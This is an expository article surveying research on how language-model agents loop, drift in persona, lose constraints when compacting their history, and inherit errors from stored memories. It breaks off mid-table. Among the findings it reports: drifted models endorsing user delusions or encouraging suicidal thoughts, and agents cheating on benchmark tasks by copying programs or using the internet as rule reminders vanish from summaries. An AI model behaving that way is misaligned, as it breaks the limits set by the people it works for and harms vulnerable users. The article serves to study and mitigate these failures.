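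The chance of repeating a whole ten-token sentence is the probability of repeating each token, raised to the tenth power. That is 0.1% when the probability per token is 0.5, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. A program that samples tokens at random would eventually leave the loop, after about nine more repeats on average at 0.99. A greedy program, which always picks the most probable token, never leaves once the repeat is the most probable choice at every position. Greedy decoding also makes loops more likely to start, because it tends to produce probable sentences, and sentences with a higher initial probability reinforced themselves faster. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which chooses at random among the most probable tokens.

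### Circular reasoning

Loops remain a problem in reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some problems require long arithmetic, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits. Others are puzzles or logical paradoxes that involve many dependent steps. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a block of digits. In a statement loop, it repeats sentences, often ones that express doubt about its answer and begin another attempt. The table shows, for some of the models tested, the percentage of problems on which each looped.

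| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Pretrained only | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Chat | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Commercial, thinking | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. Larger models did not reliably loop less, as Qwen3-32B looped about as often as Qwen3-8B. Loops were much rarer on ordinary hard problems. On the 2025 AIME, no model looped on more than 10% of problems, and only one of the commercial models looped at all.

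Statement loops usually begin at an impasse, when the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent and take up a growing share of its attention. The model also repeats its ideas before its words. Duan and colleagues sorted the hidden states of a run's sentences into 200 clusters and found the run already cycling through the same few clusters while its wording still varied. Numerical loops can start when a calculation correctly produces repeating digits, which fill the recent context and make more of the same digits likely.

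Attention may also help keep a loop going. The models attended mostly to the beginning of the text and to the latest tokens, so once repeats filled the recent text, much of their attention went to the repeats. Their uncertainty about the next token then fell almost to zero. These findings come from comparing looping runs with normal ones, so they don't establish that the attention pattern causes the loop.

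A simple classifier could distinguish looping from normal hidden states with over 99% accuracy. Predicting a statement loop before the words repeat is harder. For each sentence $i$, the classifier produces a score $x_i$, which is higher when the state looks more like a loop. A program then accumulates the amount by which the scores exceed their normal average $r$:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r).$$

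The detector raises an alarm when $S_i$ stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began, but it also raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal runs.

These tests used equal numbers of looping and normal runs. If only 5% of runs looped, a detector that caught 74% of them and falsely flagged 24% of normal runs would be correct in about one of every seven alarms. That may be good enough to trigger a quick check, but not to end the run.

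### Paraphrases that alternate

A loop can also repeat every second step. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds before, rather than moving steadily further from the original. GPT-4o-mini, for example, alternated between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection".

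The researchers scored the strength of the cycle as 1 minus the average edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each version and the one two rounds earlier. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A single direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source text, so versions no more alike than that would score 0.32.

The cycle has two steps because a paraphrase has to differ from its source. The previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one, and the model has already assigned it a high probability. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a text that differed from both the current and previous versions, it settled into a three-step cycle. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth, also produced two-step cycles.

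The cycles survived several disturbances. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Switching between models or prompts didn't remove the cycles either. The procedure may have contributed to them, because it generated ten candidates per round and continued with the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning.

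### Debates between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two models debated a controversial topic for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. In self-play debates, both were copies of the same model. A program turned each reply into a vector of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Self-play debates started close together in this vector space and moved apart over the turns, and each model's debates tended to finish in their own region.

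To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping used the score

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model $A$'s final replies from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between a final reply by $A$ and one by $B$. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula can't produce a lower one. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres of the two regions, then

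$$d^2(A,B) = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 + W(A) + W(B).$$

Dividing by $W(A)$ always gives a score of at least 1, and two models with identical regions would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Two other findings are better evidence for separate regions. Selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with different random seeds, and models still moved apart when nobody assigned them a side.

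Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each one's final reply moved towards its partner's self-play endpoint. A pull of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the full distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Paired models' final replies were also 24% closer together on average than their self-play endpoints.

Neither number is a clean measure of influence. Two replies from the same conversation will share some content even if neither model affects the other's style. Chance can also make a model appear to move toward its partner. If its self-play reply happens to be unusual, its next reply will probably be closer to its own average, which is often closer to the partner too.

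A separate analysis of style gives clearer evidence that some models influence others. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more with it than in self-play. Some models' opinions moved towards the middle, while Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known end state of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very little vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

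Scott Alexander proposed that the conversation amplifies a small bias, as each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If the tone grew by 5% per turn, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 turns. This would explain why the pattern grows, but not why this tendency comes to dominate rather than another. Self-play doesn't amplify every tendency. When Ko and Geiping let copies discuss a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at moderate levels instead of becoming more extreme.

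Another explanation, which draws on an essay by Nostalgebraist, is that training leaves the assistant's character only loosely defined. Without a human to respond to, the model may default to the manner its training reinforced most. The two explanations are compatible, since training could create the bias that the conversation then amplifies.

### Persona drift and the Assistant Axis

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure it from a model's hidden states. They had three open-weight models answer questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the characters' average hidden state from the default assistant's to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A state's position along this axis indicates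 how closely the model keeps to its default character.

When the researchers pushed the hidden states far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, poetic style. This resembles the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, but the study didn't include a Claude model.

The researchers then used other language models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness moved them away from it. In individual cases, after drifting, a model supported a user's delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts.

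The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that this position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. Drift therefore looks less like a loop driven by the model's own output. However, users also react to what the model has said, so the feedback may pass through them.

To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which changes the hidden state $h$ while the model runs:

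$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the state's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If a state falls below $\tau$, the program adds just enough of $v$ to bring it back to $\tau$; otherwise the state stays the same. Applying the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

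The evidence on natural drift is weaker. Lu and colleagues replayed a few conversations with capping switched on, and the models no longer endorsed delusions or social withdrawal. But the replays kept the original user messages, so they can't show how a person would have responded to the safer replies.

### Do these patterns deserve to be called attractors?

Even if conversations keep ending in the same pattern, that isn't enough to show that the pattern is an attractor. A model with a strong style would end every debate in that style even if the earlier turns had no effect on it. A better test is to disturb the loop, compare it with an undisturbed copy and check whether it returns to the same pattern. The test should also check whether the pattern disappears when the model no longer receives its own output.

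Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran disturbance tests on GPT-4o-mini. The program fed the model its own output for 30 steps and inserted other text halfway through. Kaplanski sorted the resulting texts into 12 clusters by similarity and recorded which cluster each run ended in.

In the append loop, the program adds each output to the existing text. After 400 tokens from a different run were inserted, 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed copy. But 35% of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters because of random sampling. Of 200 disturbed runs, 69 changed cluster immediately. By the last step, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to a third, and only 13 had returned to the original. More should have returned if the original cluster were a strong attractor.

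This loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so the inserted text eventually dropped out of the context. Some of the loop's apparent stability came from this deletion. After a 400-token insertion, fewer than 40% of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. When the program kept the full history, the share was about half, and it was 75–80% after a 1,500-token insertion.

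In the replace loop, each output replaces all the previous text. Inserted text nearly always changed where the run ended, but this is trivial because the insertion became the loop's entire state. When the model read the inserted text but the program kept the model's own output as the next state, only 12–32% of runs ended somewhere different.

In the dialogue loop, which alternates between two speakers, 20 tokens of off-topic text left 70% of runs in a different cluster from their undisturbed copy, while 400 tokens did so in only 58%. If the text were causing the switches, more text should generally have caused more of them, so ordinary variation between runs may account for many of the switches.

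Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes at least three of four tests, such as staying in a region for longer than a comparison without feedback would predict. The append and replace loops passed, while the dialogue loop was borderline and failed a stricter version. None of the tests requires the loop to return after text is inserted, so the label means less than "attractor" suggests. The paraphrase cycles fit the label better, since they persisted despite new edits in every round.

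The assistant persona sometimes returns too. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it moved far from the assistant end. After several ordinary how-to questions, it came back and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. The return depended on what the user asked, so it doesn't show that the persona would recover by itself.

### Drift that levels off

Drift doesn't always grow as a conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared three open models with GPT-4.1, their stand-in for a model that stays true to the original goal. At each turn, they measured how far each model's next-token probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's. In an eight-turn writing task with increasingly contradictory instructions, and in simulated customer-service conversations, the divergence fluctuated within a limited range rather than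 growing steadily.

They then fitted the change from turn to turn:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}.$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall, and the divergence levels off at $-a/b$. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. However, $b$ would also be negative, at about −1, if each turn's divergence were an independent random number, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The flat curves are therefore better evidence against runaway drift than the fitted force is, though they cover only short conversations.

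Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level of divergence for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. In some runs, the divergence rose again in later turns.

### The costs of breaking a pattern

The simplest remedy for repetition is a sampling penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used or forbids repeated phrases altogether. But correct text often has to repeat. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the same six digits, and a program must spell `connect_timeout` the same way each time. A penalty applied regardless of why the text repeats can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

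Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.999 and only one alternative. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers that probability to 0.990, so the chance of repeating all ten tokens falls from 99% to 90%. A higher temperature also makes errors more likely in the rest of the text. On LoopBench, higher temperatures reduced looping, but numerical loops still occurred at a temperature of 1. Randomness is more useful before a loop forms than after one token has nearly all the probability.

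Training can target harmful repetition more precisely. Xu and colleagues built artificial texts in which one sentence repeats many times and trained the model with the loss

$$-\log\!\big(1 - |p_n - \lambda\,p_{n-1}|\big),$$

where $p_n$ is the probability of a token in the $n$th repeat. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when each repeat is half as probable as the one before. Mixing these texts with ordinary training teaches the model to avoid repeating sentences while still copying names and phrases. This reduced repetition without raising perplexity, but it requires further training and penalises only exact repeats. Circular reasoning can begin while the wording is still changing.

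An early-warning system can interrupt a run without changing the model, but it sometimes raises false alarms. If the repeated sentences stay in the context after the interruption, the model can copy them again, so restarting from a point before the repetition is safer than adding an instruction to stop.

Activation capping requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of a commercial model normally don't have. It may also restrict legitimate uses, because requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant end. The four capability tests didn't measure creative writing or role-play.

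## What an agent loses when it summarises its own history

Removing failed attempts from the context can help a model, but on long tasks the software has to remove text whether or not it is harmful. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and a coding agent can produce several times that number on one task. Most agents therefore shorten their history, a process called compaction, usually by having the model summarise it. Each summary builds on the one before, so omissions and errors can carry over from one to the next.

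### How coding agents compact their history

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The software counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction at a threshold below the model's limit.
2. It sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. It replaces the conversation with the summary, and the agent carries on.
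4. New messages and tool results collect after the summary until the total reaches the threshold again. The model then summarises the old summary together with the new material.

Google's Gemini CLI works in much the same way. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent, can also shorten or delete old tool outputs without using the model to write anything.

Agents often keep the full transcript on disk, so they could write each summary from the original. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a single 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token session by Claude Fable 5 would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each new summary on the previous one. Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction (summarising the history) can make the model less accurate.

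### Why one summary can't serve every later question

The model has to write the summary before it knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this with two functions. A condenser turns the history $X$ into a message of at most $B$ bits, and an interpreter later answers a question $q$ from that message alone:

$$\hat a = \mathrm{Int}(\mathrm{Cond}(X),\, q).$$

The condenser doesn't receive $q$, so one message has to serve every possible question. The smallest sufficient $B$ provably equals the one-way communication complexity of the problem, which is the number of bits one person must send to another who alone knows the question. Known results about communication therefore also apply to summaries.

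Suppose an agent finds that a project uses 500 software packages, each with a 32-bit identifier, and a user may later ask whether the project uses any given package. To always answer correctly, the agent must store at least $500\log_2(2^{32}/500)$, or about 11,500 bits, which is not much less than the 16,000 bits needed to list all the identifiers. If the agent may wrongly answer "yes" for 1% of absent packages, a compact table called a Bloom filter needs only about 4,800 bits.

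A language model's summary may fall far short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be about whether an item was on the list. The answers were little better than guesses, while a Bloom filter of the same size made far fewer errors.

The theory covers a single compaction. If the agent compacts repeatedly and each pass keeps a fraction $k$ of the facts in the previous summary, a fraction $k^n$ of the original facts remains after $n$ passes. With $k = 0.9$, about 15 of 20 facts remain after three passes and about 7 after ten. Once a summary omits a fact, later summaries based on it cannot restore that fact.

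An agent can sometimes recover a fact elsewhere. If it finds a fraction $g$ of the missing facts again between passes, the share $x$ present after each pass follows

$$x_{n+1} = k\big(x_n + g(1-x_n)\big), \qquad \text{which levels off at} \qquad \frac{kg}{1-k(1-g)}.$$

With $k = 0.9$, the share settles at 82% if $g = 0.5$ and falls towards zero if $g = 0$. An agent can recover a 30-second connection timeout by rereading the configuration file. But if a user asked it in conversation never to edit that file, the request may exist only in the context.

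### Missing facts and invented ones

A summary can omit a true fact or add a false one. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) asked Claude in March 2026 to compress 2,000 drug measurements to about a thirty-seventh of their length, then asked it 20 questions about them. It answered eight correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. It gave no wrong answers, but with only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could still be as high as 14%.

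Agents sometimes continue working from invented facts. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined failures after compaction in web research and coding. In about 90% of them, the summary had left out information, such as the correct one of three candidate answers. The rest involved false content. In one of these, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the resulting edits broke the code.

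Losing the reason for a conclusion can also lead to a false claim. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray line breaks. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.8-27B, decided to intercept the program's own copy function but stated this only in its reasoning. The default summariser in Pi, the coding software they used, doesn't receive that reasoning. After compaction, the original agent told the user the approach was impossible and built a workaround.

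When the session was restarted repeatedly from just before the compaction, the agent kept its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary. Of those 35 summaries, 26 included, without qualification, the claim that an extension could not intercept the copy function. Some agents then treated this claim as something they had confirmed themselves.

The wording of the false statement didn't clearly predict which Qwen runs would fail, so the missing plan may have mattered more. The uncompacted agents often had the same doubts but resolved them, whereas the compacted agents had to work through them again. GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer model, did no better, keeping the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary. Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had changed the agent's course, so these rates don't measure how often that happens in general.

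An error in an agent's summary may persist even after the agent sees direct evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrote its memory after every action. The memory recorded that a metal pot contained an unknown substance and that the agent was in the bathroom. The agent then observed an empty pot in a kitchen. Its next version of the memory corrected the location but still recorded the unknown substance, and that error remained through several more observations of the empty pot. The location later became wrong again.

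### Unusual constraints replaced by defaults

Zahn and Chana also tested whether a project's decisions survive compaction. They placed 20 unusual constraints in an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once in passing. For example, the project had to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 and retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. They then simulated rounds of compaction with further work in between. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

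| Rounds of compaction | Total compression | Constraints still correct | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 53% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. When the summary omitted a constraint, the model reverted to the usual default and continued with full confidence. A direct question about a missing measurement at least shows the model what it lacks, but when it writes code to retry a request, nothing in the summary indicates that the project ever had an unusual limit.

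The 31-fold compression was severe, reducing a 23,000-character conversation to about 740 characters, or 37 per constraint. Zahn and Chana's results for isolated facts also varied widely between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions after fivefold compression in one test, but 40% after much stronger compression in the other. The experiment shows how constraints can disappear, but the 46% figure is a poor estimate for an ordinary coding session.

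### Steady scores despite missing rules

Seven months later, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. The compaction threshold varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but only 0.38 at 160,000.

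The instructions for rebuilding programs included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked which rules each summary still contained. The compaction counts below cover all three kinds of task.

| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | At 380,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
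|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 | 80% |

Rules disappeared even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models summarised more often and lost more rules from the start. After ten summaries, 36% of the rules remained, compared with the under 3% that would have remained if every summary had kept the same share as the first. Some rules, or some models' summaries of them, therefore last much longer than others.

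Scores could stay steady because the agents' work was in files. After a compaction, an agent could reread its code and work out what to do next. The goal was also fixed, and no user added instructions during the task. These benchmarks are therefore good evidence that agents can resume saved work, but weak evidence about information that exists only in the conversation. The study also had only two runs per setting on each task, so it could have missed moderate effects on the scores.

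Agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so missing rules didn't explain when the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. The experiment shows that rules disappear from summaries, but not that their loss leads to more violations.

In 44 real coding sessions, users had given 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. A summariser may mainly keep what the agent needs to continue, and the agent can continue without knowing what it must not change.

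### Checking a summary against the next steps

Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its full context while another process writes the summary. The steps the agent takes in the meantime show which information it needs. The agent's model, prompted separately, then checks whether the summary contains the facts behind those steps and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the software repairs the summary before switching to it.

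The check worked because many errors had early effects. In web research, 97% of errors first became visible in the agent's next step. In coding, 60% appeared in the next step and 88% within three. Compared with accepting every summary, the method raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Letting the agent continue during compaction without checking the summary didn't improve accuracy.

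The tests used models with 9 and 36 billion parameters, with compaction at only 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The check also can't reliably protect a rule that doesn't apply to the next few steps. If an agent won't reach a forbidden file for another hour, its next steps won't show that the summary has lost the rule about that file.

### Deleting structured pieces

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a way to shorten an agent's history without rewriting all of it. The agent divides its work into episodes of exploration, such as reading files, and action, such as editing them, and records which explorations each action relied on. When the context grows too large, a fixed program removes content from the oldest finished actions first, because their effects are already in the files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that depends on it, and it never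 deletes a user's message.

This prevents a summariser from changing constraints that users state directly, but the agent can still mislabel an episode, forget a dependency or write a false description of what it found.

An agent completed 89 tasks in one session with an average accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 68.4% when each task had its own session. However, the tasks were independent, so forgetting earlier ones did little harm. Semenov and Dorofeev compared the method with compaction on only three software projects, where the method cost 23% less. On the Linux kernel, the agent didn't have to rediscover details that compaction had lost, but it later got stuck and needed help.

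### Keeping exact records outside the context

Zahn and Chana store each fact in a database under its subject and property, such as "request" and "retry limit", so that an agent can look up the exact value when it needs it. This avoids the limit on summaries, because the question is known when the lookup happens. In their tests, all stored facts and constraints survived compaction. But the agent still has to query the database, and unusual wording caused a fifth of lookups to fail in one test.

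Saving an agent's full history doesn't ensure that the agent uses it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, results didn't improve. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Woolford and Suzuki's own method keeps all user messages and the agent's visible text word for word, shortens tool calls and provides a search tool for the full record. With this method, the agent kept its plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 under the default summary. Searches returned the original plan in six runs, and the agent followed it in five of them. A version that couldn't retrieve earlier reasoning still succeeded in 40 of 70 runs, probably because the visible text contained enough clues to reconstruct the plan.

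A simpler way to preserve permanent rules is to put them in the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions. In the setup that Salle and colleagues used, the software puts this block back into the context after every compaction, so a rule there, unlike one in an ordinary message, doesn't depend on the summary.

### Training the writer to resist inherited errors

One of the training methods that Choi and colleagues compare tries to reduce the influence of errors in the previous memory. The program alters the incoming text and measures how much the model's internal representation of the next version changes:

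$$\rho = \frac{\lVert q-\tilde q\rVert}{\lVert \phi(m)-\phi(\tilde m)\rVert+\delta}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \max(0,\rho-1)^2.$$

$m$ and $\tilde m$ are the original and altered memories, $\phi$ turns each into a vector, $q$ and $\tilde q$ are the resulting internal representations, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The ratio $\rho$ is a gain, and the penalty applies only when $\rho$ exceeds 1.

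With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 48.6. Success on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 92.5% to 94.8%, a difference of three tasks out of 134. Training the model to predict a signal related to reward worked slightly better. Combining all four methods worked less well than using either of these two alone.

These scores don't show that the agent inherited fewer errors, because the same weights wrote the memories and chose the actions, so training could have improved the actions directly. Choi and colleagues traced errors in only one run, which they chose afterwards from the runs of the agent without the extra training. As in a recurrent network, a lower gain can weaken correct memories as well as errors, and they didn't measure how many true facts survived.

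## Lessons and experiences an agent stores for later tasks

A summary of an agent's history matters only until the task ends. A note in a memory store can affect every later task, so an error in it may cause failures for weeks. Many agents write such notes after each task so that they can improve while their weights stay fixed. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. The software records what the agent did and what happened.
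3. The agent, another model, a test or a user judges whether the attempt succeeded.
4. A language model may distil a lesson from one or more records.
5. When a new task arrives, the software retrieves records or lessons from similar tasks and puts them into the context.
6. The agent attempts the new task, which produces the next record.

The store can hold raw records of the actions and observations in individual runs, inferred rules about what the agent should do in general, or both. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from storing runs to correcting them one at a time, and then to extracting rules from many of them. Rules take up less of the context and can apply to new situations, but they leave out the evidence. For example, the rule "use 300-second timeouts" leaves out the configuration file with the 30 in it, which a raw record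 of the misread timeout would still contain.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. For each task, the software retrieved records of the most similar earlier tasks. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output stored for that task, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following.

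Copying a record helps only if the record is correct. Each of the three agents started with 100 or 180 records, and the researchers varied which new attempts each agent stored. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| New attempts stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
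| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

When the hospital agent stored every attempt, it had more than twice as many records as when it stored only correct ones, but it was a third as accurate. In the driving task, even storing attempts that a language model had approved made the agent perform worse than storing nothing new. The last row shows what a nearly perfect judge could achieve, but this judge relies on an answer key, which an agent in ordinary use rarely has.

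To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the outputs in the retrieved driving records with the correct ones. The gap between the ordinary run and this corrected run widened over time when the agent stored all attempts, or those the language model approved, but closed when it stored only good attempts.

A simple model shows how filtering stored records reduces an agent's errors. Suppose the agent errs on 10% of tasks after it retrieves a correct record and on 70% after it retrieves a wrong one. If a share $x$ of the records is wrong and the agent retrieves records at random, its next attempt is wrong with probability $0.1 + 0.6x$. If it stores every attempt, the wrong share settles at 25%, where $x = 0.1 + 0.6x$. A judge that keeps out 80% of the wrong attempts lowers the wrong share to 2.5% and the agent's error rate to 11.5%.

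In practice, agents retrieve some memories far more often than others. In the memory stores that *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) examined, the most-used 10% of memories accounted for 21% to 62% of all uses. One wrong record that an agent retrieves often can therefore do more damage than many wrong records it rarely retrieves.

### How a faulty rule can outlive its deletion

A faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape the agent's behaviour, and a model can then infer the same rule from records of that behaviour. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction. For example, if a developer deletes the faulty note "use 300-second timeouts", the records of a dozen earlier tasks may still show the agent setting that timeout. A model that searches those records for useful habits could infer the rule again.

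For one round of distillation, they write the chance that this happens and the new rule enters the store as

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the records include a run made with a faulty rule in the context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then also faulty, and $\eta$ is the chance that the store accepts it. Each factor corresponds to a place where a design can interrupt the process, though their product isn't a growth rate.

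Wang and colleagues ran several memory designs for ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then froze the memory and tested the agents on other tasks. ExpeL, an earlier method, extracts rules from successful and failed runs. The table gives success rates (%) in ALFWorld, the simulated household.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 88.0 | 96.7 |
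| Raw records | 41.6 | 84.4 | 96.0 |
| Inferred rules | 42.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Raw records and inferred rules | 33.3 | 81.9 | 95.3 |

ExpeL nearly eliminated Gemma-4's failures but reduced Llama-4-Scout's successes by three-quarters. Stored rules can't fully explain that decline, because another method that stored rules helped Llama-4-Scout. ExpeL also lowered Gemma-4's success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 43.3% to 38.6%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 40.6% without memory, 49.0% with inferred rules and 53.5% with raw records of the runs the rules came from.

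The evidence that errors pass from old rules to new ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, new rules were more often suspect if they had a suspect ancestor, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern without any inherited error.

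They also gave Qwen3-Coder-Next prepared rules on 30 tasks involving simulated apps. It solved 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with faulty rules. The gap between faulty rules and no rules is only about one task, so this test is stronger evidence that correct rules help than that faulty ones hurt.

### What repeated rewriting does to sound lessons

Lessons can become faulty even when all the runs they came from were correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 19 coloured-grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved every time without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons. Its accuracy on the same puzzles stayed at 100% when it wrote lessons from all 19 solutions at once, but fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its lessons after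 each puzzle.

Some of that fall was likely anyway, because the researchers had chosen puzzles on which the model happened to have a perfect score. A larger test on 33 puzzles, with ten repetitions, partly avoids this problem. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles may have raised the score without memory, but it can't explain the decline between the first round and the tenth.

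The researchers then restricted what the model could do at each update, keeping the stream of solutions the same. This was GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates:

| Permitted update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
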